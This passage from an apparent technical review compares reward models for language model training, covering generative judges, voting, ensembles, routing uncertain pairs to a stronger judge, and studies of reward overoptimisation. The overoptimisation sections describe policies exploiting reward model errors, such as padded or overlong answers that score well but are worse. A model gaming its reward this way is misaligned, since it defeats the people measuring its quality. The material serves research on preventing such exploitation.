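Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, timed two models judging the same pairs of responses. An 8-billion-parameter pairwise model, which reads both responses and returns a single number, took 107 seconds on four A100s to judge the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers, took 1,113 seconds to judge the same pairs. On the 11,943 pairs in RM-Bench, the pairwise model took 518 seconds and DeepSeek-R1 took 5,642 seconds.

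Both ratios are between 10 and 11, but they don't measure computation. The R1 service handled 200 requests a minute, so 2,985 requests would have taken 15 minutes however fast the model was. R1 also ran on separate hardware, whose cost the timings don't reflect.

Several papers from 2026 try to make what a reward model writes before it judges more useful or shorter. *C2* (2026) has the model first write a rubric (a list of criteria), which made it 2.3 to 2.4 times slower per example than a reasoning reward model without rubrics. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses the reasoning into hidden steps that the model doesn't put into words. When both models had to take exactly 50 steps per example, the compressed model took 45.7 seconds on a test and an ordinary generative model took 46.5. A hidden step therefore takes about as long as a written token, so the method can save time only by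 using fewer steps.

Compressing written reasoning can save a lot of computation. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model rather than a reward model, but the bottleneck was the same. Its developers replaced about 2,840 written reasoning tokens per case with ten compressed ones, and its input throughput tripled from 166,000 to 498,000 tokens a minute.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines quick scalar scoring with slower written reasoning. Its two versions saved 31% and 39% of tokens on RewardBench but only about 6% on JudgeBench, which has much harder questions. Systems of this kind save the fewest tokens on hard questions, where people most want a generative judge.

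### Why repeating a scalar score gains nothing

Averaging helps only if the errors differ. Suppose each of $k$ scores has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two scores have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the errors are independent, their correlation $\rho$ is 0 and averaging eight scores cuts the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/8$. If $\rho$ is 0.8, averaging eight scores cuts it only to $0.825\sigma^2$, and no number of scores brings it below $0.8\sigma^2$. When a scalar model scores the same text repeatedly, it makes the same error every time, so $\rho$ is 1 and averaging does not reduce the error.

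A generative model has the same problem if it always writes the most likely next token, because it then produces the same critique every time. Developers get different critiques by having the model choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. This makes each critique slightly worse on average, so the first few samples only make up for the loss in quality.

### How DeepSeek-GRM learns to vote

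To combine $k$ samples, DeepSeek-GRM adds its grades, which run from 1 to 10:

$$S_i^*=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j},$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the grade of response $i$ in sample $j$. With 32 samples the total can be anything from 32 to 320. Shuffling the responses before each sample stops the model from always favouring whichever comes first.

In the first of its two training stages, the model imitates a larger model's judgments. When the larger model was given the correct answer as a hint, it sometimes took a shortcut in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage, reinforcement learning, uses no hints. The model writes four judgments per example, and training makes the better ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and when Liu, Wang and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model became biased towards some subjects. The two stages took 19.2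 and 15.6 hours on 128 A100s, or about 4,450 GPU-hours in total.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the accuracy of a single random sample, which averaged 67.8 over the four sets of tests before this stage and 67.9 after it. But it nearly doubled the gain from eight votes, from 1.5 points to 2.7.

### What the votes add

The table gives the average over the same four sets of tests. The "no randomness" column is for a model that always writes the most likely next token.

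| Method | No randomness | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with meta reward model | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first stage only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
| Pairwise judge, majority vote | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| Pairwise judge, token probabilities | – | – | 68.1 | – |
| CLoud (semi-scalar) | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |

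The DeepSeek team reports that 32 votes add 3.1 points over a single randomly sampled judgment. A developer who wants only one judgment would turn the randomness off and get 69.9, and 32 votes add only 1.1 points to that. The pairwise judge did slightly worse with eight votes than with a single judgment with the randomness off.

The scalar baseline's average is printed as 68.6, but two totals were probably swapped in the paper, which would make it 70.0. DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes scores 2.4 points higher than the printed average, or 1.0 point higher if the totals were swapped, and uses up to 48 times as many operations under the assumptions above.

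Voting makes a model more consistent, which raises accuracy on pairs it usually judges correctly and lowers it on pairs it usually gets wrong. If a model picks the better of two responses 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes will be right 73% of the time, but if it picks the better response only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 27% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM was close to guessing on code, and its accuracy there was still about 50% with 32 votes.

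CLoud writes a critique and then returns a number from a scalar output layer. Averaging eight of these numbers added only 0.3 points. Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that the numbers hardly varied even when the critiques differed a lot, so their errors must have been highly correlated. CLoud was also at a disadvantage in training, because the team had no way to read a verdict from a critique before the output layer existed, and so couldn't filter out bad critiques.

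Another semi-scalar method did better. It weights the pairwise judge's votes by the probability of the verdict token, and eight samples then added 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 without the weighting. Semi-scalar models can therefore gain from repeated sampling, though less than DeepSeek-GRM does.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare taking more samples with using a bigger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5, and one judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4. The larger model was trained without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 filtered judgments, so the comparison favours voting. But it uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so one judgment from it takes far fewer operations than 32 from the smaller model.

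### A scalar model that filters critiques

The best results in the table depend on a *meta reward model*, which is itself a pointwise scalar model. It predicts whether a judgment by DeepSeek-GRM is correct. It is trained with the cross-entropy loss on past judgments, labelled 1 if they gave the best response the highest grade and 0 otherwise. Voting then uses only the half of the judgments that the model scores as most likely to be correct.

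With this filter, DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.0 with eight critiques, a point more than with 32 unfiltered ones. The filter is the same size as DeepSeek-GRM, so reading each critique along with the original text takes another 1.5 units of computation on the scale above. Eight filtered critiques therefore take 8 × 3 = 24 units, half as much as 32 unfiltered ones. Extra computation raised the score more when it was used to check critiques with a scalar model than when it was used to write more critiques with the generative model.

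Although a scalar model gains nothing from reading the same text twice, reading something new about the response, such as a critique, can improve its score.

DeepSeek-GRM scored below the plain scalar baseline on tasks with checkable answers, even with voting. The baseline scored 66.7 in a single pass, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 without randomness, 60.4 with 32 votes and 63.2 with the filter. Using only the critique that the meta reward model rated highest raised its score to 65.2, but lowered the average over all four sets from 72.8 to 71.5.

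Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models learn hidden features of reasoning problems and their solutions, while a generative model needs strong reasoning skills to check a solution properly. Generative models built on stronger base models might therefore do better.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

*Reasoning reward models* are generative models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested one, DeepSeek-R1, on 300 examples from RewardBench. It scored 84.9, slightly below a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM that had completed only the imitation stage of training. R1 had the highest score of any model on Reasoning, 95.6, but scored only 73.3 on Safety. The team concluded that long reasoning doesn't significantly improve a general-purpose reward model.

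That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. When Xu and colleagues tested R1 on all of RewardBench, it scored 92.3 overall and 91.1 on Safety. Sampling error can't easily explain an 18-point difference on Safety, even with 300 examples. The two teams probably asked R1 for its verdict in different ways, and that mattered more than the length of its reasoning.

Liu, Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by asking the same model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether solutions were correct, both with and without long reasoning.

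| Qwen3-8B | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 26.5 | 76.7 |
| Judging mathematics solutions | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Judging code | 69.5 | 81.3 |

Long reasoning nearly tripled the model's score on competition problems but hardly improved its judgment of mathematics. Its judgment of code improved much more. The model was not specifically trained to judge, so a reasoning reward model might benefit more from generating the same amount of text.

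During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM's critiques grew longer mainly on reasoning tasks, hardly grew on chat, and became slightly shorter on safety. R1 wrote far more than DeepSeek-GRM, but was more accurate only on the reasoning part of RewardBench and, by a smaller margin, on easy chat.

Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, argue that the focus of a critique matters more than its length. They found that an earlier reasoning reward model covered many criteria in little depth. Their model works in two turns. In the first, it picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems with each response. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. Reinforcement learning penalises wrong verdicts, and penalises badly formatted output much more heavily.

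Jiao and colleagues report the best average so far over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. They say scalar models also spread their attention too thinly, because they have to judge everything at once. But they measured focus by counting the tokens a model writes about each criterion, which can't be done for scalar models because they don't write any text.

How good a reasoning model looks also depends on which scalar model it is compared with. One comparison included Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 67.3 on RM-Bench. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 82.6, about 15 points higher, without generating any text.

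*C2* tests whether its reward model's advantage comes from its design or from extra computation, and reports that the advantage remains when computation is matched. In a separate test, C2 and an ordinary reasoning reward model each chose the best of eight responses to every prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 72.6 on Arena-Hard after training on C2's choices and 70.4 after training on the other model's. That gain may justify doubling the time when the choices are made once, before training, but in reinforcement learning the delay would recur at every step.

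### Ensembles, dropout and random scores

The simplest way to get different scores from scalar models is to train several of them. An ensemble of $k$ models takes $k$ times as much computation to train and run, and $k$ times as much storage. By the arithmetic above, three scalar models would therefore take twice as many operations as one 500-token critique, but they could run at the same time, without the delay of writing a critique.

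Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, tested ensembles of three models with 44 million parameters each. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The ensembles took 64.6 seconds to score RewardBench, compared with 21.9 seconds for one model.

| Method | RMB | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
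| One model | 42.7 | 55.1 |
| Ensemble, average | 41.9 | 55.1 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 41.1 | 55.0 |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 41.6 | 55.2 |

None of the ensembles was clearly more accurate than a single model. The three models had the same architecture and training data, so they probably made many of the same mistakes, and $\rho$ was close to 1. They were also barely better than guessing on RewardBench. Larger models trained on different data might gain more from averaging. These ensembles are mainly meant to make a score harder to exploit during optimisation, which accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure.

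Dropout gives several scores for the same input without training several models, because each pass switches off a random part of the network. Xu and colleagues note that each score needs a full pass. The average of many scores is usually close to the complete network's score, so the benefit is mostly an estimate of how uncertain that score is.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to get varied scores with less computation. A frozen network encodes the text, and a small output network then turns random noise into a score in ten steps. By default, the method draws 32 scores and combines them. If it averages them, the result approaches the mean of the distribution the output network has learned, which an ordinary regression model could learn to predict directly. The spread of the 32 scores contains more new information than their average does.

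### Refining a trained score

Lochab and Zhang's own method adds a small network to a finished reward model and leaves the original weights alone. The network takes the hidden state $e$ of a response and a possible score $r$, and returns a number $f(e,r)$ for how well they fit together. This defines a probability for every score:

$$p(r\mid e)=\frac{e^{f(e,r)}}{Z(e)},$$

where $Z(e)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 (the $e$ raised to a power is the usual constant). The refined score is the $r$ with the highest $f$. To find it, the method starts from the original score and moves uphill in up to 50 small steps.

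The training examples come from the reward model's own scores. Lochab and Zhang first drop the roughly 25% of pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. For each remaining response, the network learns to distinguish the original score, with a little noise added, from 768 random alternatives. This teaches it which scores normally go with which hidden states, so it can correct a score that is unusual for its hidden state.

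In one example, a prompt asks for a speech on why one gender is superior. The original model gave 7.10 to a refusal and 10.59 to a speech that complied. After refinement, the refusal scored 6.46 and the speech scored 0.49.

| Original model | RMB, before | RMB, after | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 42.7 | 46.0 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 38.8 | 41.1 | 58.2 | 59.1 |
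| 2.6 billion | 40.1 | 42.6 | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| 8 billion (Skywork) | 66.7 | 66.9 | 93.1 | 93.4 |

The three weak models gained two to three points on RMB, but the strong one gained almost nothing. The strong model's improvement on RewardBench came mostly from Chat-Hard, where it gained about five pairs. The weak models were all trained on the same data and were much worse than Skywork's models at every size, so the method seems to help poor reward models more than good ones.

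Refinement took 42.5 seconds with the smallest model, about twice as long as computing the original score. Relative to scoring, refinement should take much less time with large models, because the small network works on a single hidden state per response and does not reprocess the text.

For the same reason, it's doubtful that the 50 steps themselves cause the gain. They search for a number that depends only on the hidden state, and a larger output layer could learn to return that number in one step. The gain may come from the extra training and the filtered data. Lochab and Zhang compare their method with the original models and ensembles, but these comparisons don't show whether it does.

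For the smallest model, the search starts at a random value whenever the original score is outside the range from −2 to 2. The original scores have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31. If they follow a bell curve, about 40% of them are outside that range, so many refined scores could vary from one run to the next.

### Sending uncertain cases to a judge

A developer can also use a small model for most comparisons and call a generative judge only when the small model's prediction is uncertain. Xu and colleagues did this with their 8-billion-parameter pairwise model, using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

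They chose a pairwise model because pointwise scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which makes disagreement between those scores an unreliable sign of uncertainty. But a developer could avoid this problem by measuring how much several pointwise models disagree about the difference between two responses' scores.

Their model computes a raw gap $g$ between the two responses and divides it by an uncertainty $u$:

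$$p=\frac{g}{u},\qquad u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features computed from the pair's hidden state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The matrix $\Sigma$, computed in an extra pass through the training data, makes $u$ close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. If $g$ is 2, for example, a familiar pair with $u=1$ gets a probability of 0.88, and an unfamiliar one with $u=1.4$ gets 0.81. The calculation needs only one model, run once for each ordering of the pair.

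The system uses $u$ rather than the size of the gap to decide which pairs go to the judge. A small gap may mean that people are evenly split, in which case a second opinion won't help. But a stronger model may judge an unfamiliar pair more accurately.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Seconds, uncertain | Seconds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
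| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 107 | 107 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 245 | 208 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 540 | 361 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 609 | 541 |
| | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 1,113 | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 | 518 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 | 5,642 |

R1 took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, presumably because they were harder. For the same total time, choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random. On RewardBench, sending R1 the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took as long as sending it a random 42.5%, and accuracy was 1.5 points higher.

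On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of pairs to R1 captured only about two thirds of the possible improvement. Many of the reward model's errors must therefore be on pairs that resemble its training data. This is the pattern to expect from a bias towards long or heavily formatted answers, which a model can learn in training and apply with confidence.

The system's scalar model was weak, trained on only 6,766 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 82.6 on RM-Bench by itself, slightly more than this system does when it sends 44.1% of pairs to R1. Better training data can raise accuracy as much as many calls to a judge, without adding computation each time the model scores a response. A router would probably still help a stronger scalar model, but there would be fewer errors to fix.

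Xu and colleagues also used the system to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, and the system compared all six pairs. Training without R1 raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 24.5 to 28.1. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons to R1 raised it to 29.8, while sending a similar number chosen at random raised it to 28.5. These differences are small, and no policy was trained on R1's verdicts alone, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit of using R1 for every comparison was preserved by routing only some of them to it.

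## Experiments that optimise a model against the score

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers chosen in advance. Training is a more demanding test, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including answers the reward model overrates. Overrating one answer in a thousand barely lowers a benchmark score, but best-of-1,000 sampling will often select such an answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. With reward models the result is *overoptimisation*, in which the learned score keeps rising but people no longer prefer the responses.

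### A large reward model in place of people

Finding the point where further optimisation makes responses worse would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

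One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for a single prompt therefore don't follow a smooth curve, although averages over many prompts do.

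To describe the averages, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average of the log ratio in the usual RLHF penalty. It is zero for an unchanged policy. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average gold scores fitted these curves:

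$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains shrink. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$.

Suppose, with invented values, that $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n sampling. With $n=1{,}000$, the KL divergence is $6.91-1.00=5.91$, so $d=2.43$ and the gain is $2.43\times(0.8-0.2\times2.43)=0.76$. The table lists other points on the same curve.

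| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 here. Beyond that, extra samples make the result worse, and the best of 60,000 samples is hardly better than the best of 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

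Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. If we again invent values, $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.25$, its curve peaks at a KL divergence of 16, with a gain of 1.0. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

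Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Selecting for higher proxy scores would therefore still raise the gold score, but only half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

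Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More data helped too, but no proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was much better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the same reward model and reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence.

An obvious weakness of the design is that the gold scores come from a model rather than a person. This model also has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share mistakes with them that the experiment can't detect.

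### What later studies changed

Methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, overoptimise as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted them well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. DPO still implies a single score for each response, based on how much more likely training has made it.

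Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

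where $p$ is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a new prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with their number.

If $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.01$, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.9, and raising the KL budget above 4.1 doesn't help. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 4.2 and 8.7. A developer with more data can therefore optimise harder, but for little extra gain. The limit on the gain applies to any method of learning from the comparisons, including one that never computes scores, so a more flexible reward model couldn't raise it. The proof still assumes that true scores exist.

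To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well (99.0%), but lines in $\sqrt M$ (80.3%) and $M$ (57.1%) did much worse. The peak score therefore clearly grows slowly with $M$, but the exact form of that growth is less certain.

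Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. It also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

### Ensembles and other defences

An ensemble can make overoptimisation harder if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models score a good answer and a padded one as follows.

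| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Padded answer | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.5 |

Two of the models overrate the padded answer. It wins on the average score but loses on the lowest score, because one model doesn't overrate it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies against a gold model. With best-of-n sampling up to $n=12{,}500$, the gold score didn't fall when the ensemble used its members' lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. The plain average led to overoptimisation when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the lowest score and the penalised average reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small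 KL penalty.

Lochab and Zhang's ensembles were no more accurate than a single model on fixed pairs of answers. But a fixed test set contains few answers that exploit a reward model's errors, and optimisation searches for such answers.

Running several full models takes a lot of computing resources, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear output layers on one shared network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this reached about the same gold score under PPO as three separate models, using little more resources than a single model. The shared model needed one epoch of training, compared with three for each separate model.

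An ensemble doesn't help when all its members make the same mistake. If model 3 had also rewarded padding and given the padded answer 1.9, that answer's lowest score would have been 1.8 and it would have won. *Helping or Herding?* concludes that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty alone didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

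Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. With the invented reinforcement learning values above, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.0 to 2.4. The calculation optimistically assumes that every round starts a fresh curve with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

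### Accuracy and spread

A reward model can also fail because the language model trained against it improves too slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can happen even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

The basic form of reinforcement learning makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the average for that prompt. The table shows two invented reward models for the egg question. Both rank all six pairs of answers correctly and use the same range of scores.

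| Answer | How often the policy gives it | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." | A third of the time | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| "Until it is done." | A third of the time | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| "Boil it for an hour." | A third of the time | −0.2 | 0.96 |
| "Egg egg egg egg." | Almost never | −1.0 | −1.00 |

The first answer scores 0.6 above the policy's average with the wide model but only 0.02 above it with the narrow model, so the first training step is 30 times weaker with the narrow model. The narrow model uses nearly its whole range to score down an answer the policy never gives.

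Razin and colleagues measure this by the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses, which is 0.24 for the wide model and 0.00027 for the narrow one. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

$$(\text{variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 900, as here, raises this minimum about tenfold. Different policies produce different responses, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another.

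The main experiment used several reward models to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with another reward model serving as the ground truth. The reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy itself. An additional reward model ranked all responses correctly but gave them scores that were much closer together. All scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
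|---|---|---|---|
| All data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

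Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't improve. For best-of-n sampling, variance is irrelevant and a perfectly accurate model is always best.

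The choice of algorithm can also hide the difference between the wide and narrow models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. In the egg example, the two models therefore produce identical training steps. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies any errors the narrow model makes in separating nearly equal answers.

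### Rewards from rankings

Generative reward models have a related problem, because a verdict such as "A is better" must be converted into a number before a policy can learn from it. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative model on the same HelpSteer3 comparisons, both from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model ranked pairs clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, though it had the advantage of also learning from the annotators' written reasons.

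The team then used each model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. To get a number from the generative model, they had it compare each response with the policy's most likely response, and used the probability of the token for "this one is better" as the reward. They tested the policies on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with a reference model's answer. The policy trained with the scalar model won 30.5% of these comparisons, and the one trained with the generative model won 31.4%. Sampling error alone is about 1.7 points, so the advantage in ranking had practically disappeared.

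Wang, Zhu and colleagues blame the conversion, because a model is usually almost certain of its verdict after writing out its reasoning. The probability is therefore close to 0 or 1 and hardly distinguishes a slightly better response from a much better one. Their alternative, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), has the generative model compare the policy's sampled responses with each other and gives each response 0.1 points per win.

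Cyclic preferences would make the win counts unreliable. Suppose the model compares each pair of three responses eight times, with each comparison counting as one vote, and prefers A to B 7–1, B to C 6–2, and C to A 5–3. Each response wins one pair, so all three would get the same reward and the policy would learn nothing. RRC therefore looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. It starts with the most lopsided pair, placing A above B, and then places B above C. This puts A above C, despite the 5–3 vote for C. The final rewards are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C.

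Another version compares each response with a small set of *anchors*, which are responses from a fixed reference policy, and rewards it for every anchor it beats. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the harder Arena-Hard v2 for policies that reason before answering.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard v2, 3B | Arena-Hard v2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
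| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Generative, token probability | 31.4 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Generative, wins among samples | 36.4 | 38.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Same, with 8 votes and no cycles | 37.8 | 40.0 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Same, with 8 votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

The paper's headline result on AlpacaEval 2, a rise from 35.8% to 41.3%, used the 8-billion-parameter generative model with anchors and eight votes. The 3-billion-parameter model gained slightly more, from 31.4% to 37.8%, with eight votes on comparisons among the samples. Removing cycles added 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and 1.9 with the larger one, which is little more than sampling error.

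RRC deliberately discards cycles and ends by giving each response one number, so its success isn't evidence that policies need a reward that can represent cycles. The anchor version is especially close to a scalar reward because it estimates how often a response would beat a fixed pool of other responses, which is a Borda count.

The paper argues that win counts also reflect how much better one response is than another. This is true when responses are compared with anchors, because two similar responses tend to beat the same anchors, but not when the sampled responses are strictly ranked against each other. Eight ranked responses always have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, however close they are in quality. This even spacing does guarantee a good spread on every prompt. A developer could get the same spacing by replacing a scalar model's scores with their ranks, but the experiments didn't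 include this, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the generative judge and how much from the spacing.

The method also needs a lot of computation. Comparing eight responses with each other takes 28 calls to the generative model, or 224 with eight votes per comparison, while a scalar model needs eight passes and generates no text. Wang, Zhu and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce computation, but comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 calls. Using eight anchors saves calls only when the policy samples more than 17 responses per prompt.

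### Separate rewards for separate qualities

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that a scalar reward is prone to exploitation because it merges several qualities into one number. They start from a general preference model whose vectors consist of three pairs of numbers, and each pair can capture a different aspect of quality.

Their method, GPRL, samples eight responses per prompt and compares each with the other seven, separately for each aspect. For each aspect, it then subtracts the group's average from each response's result and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with a single score. A weighted sum of the three results determines how strongly to reinforce the response.

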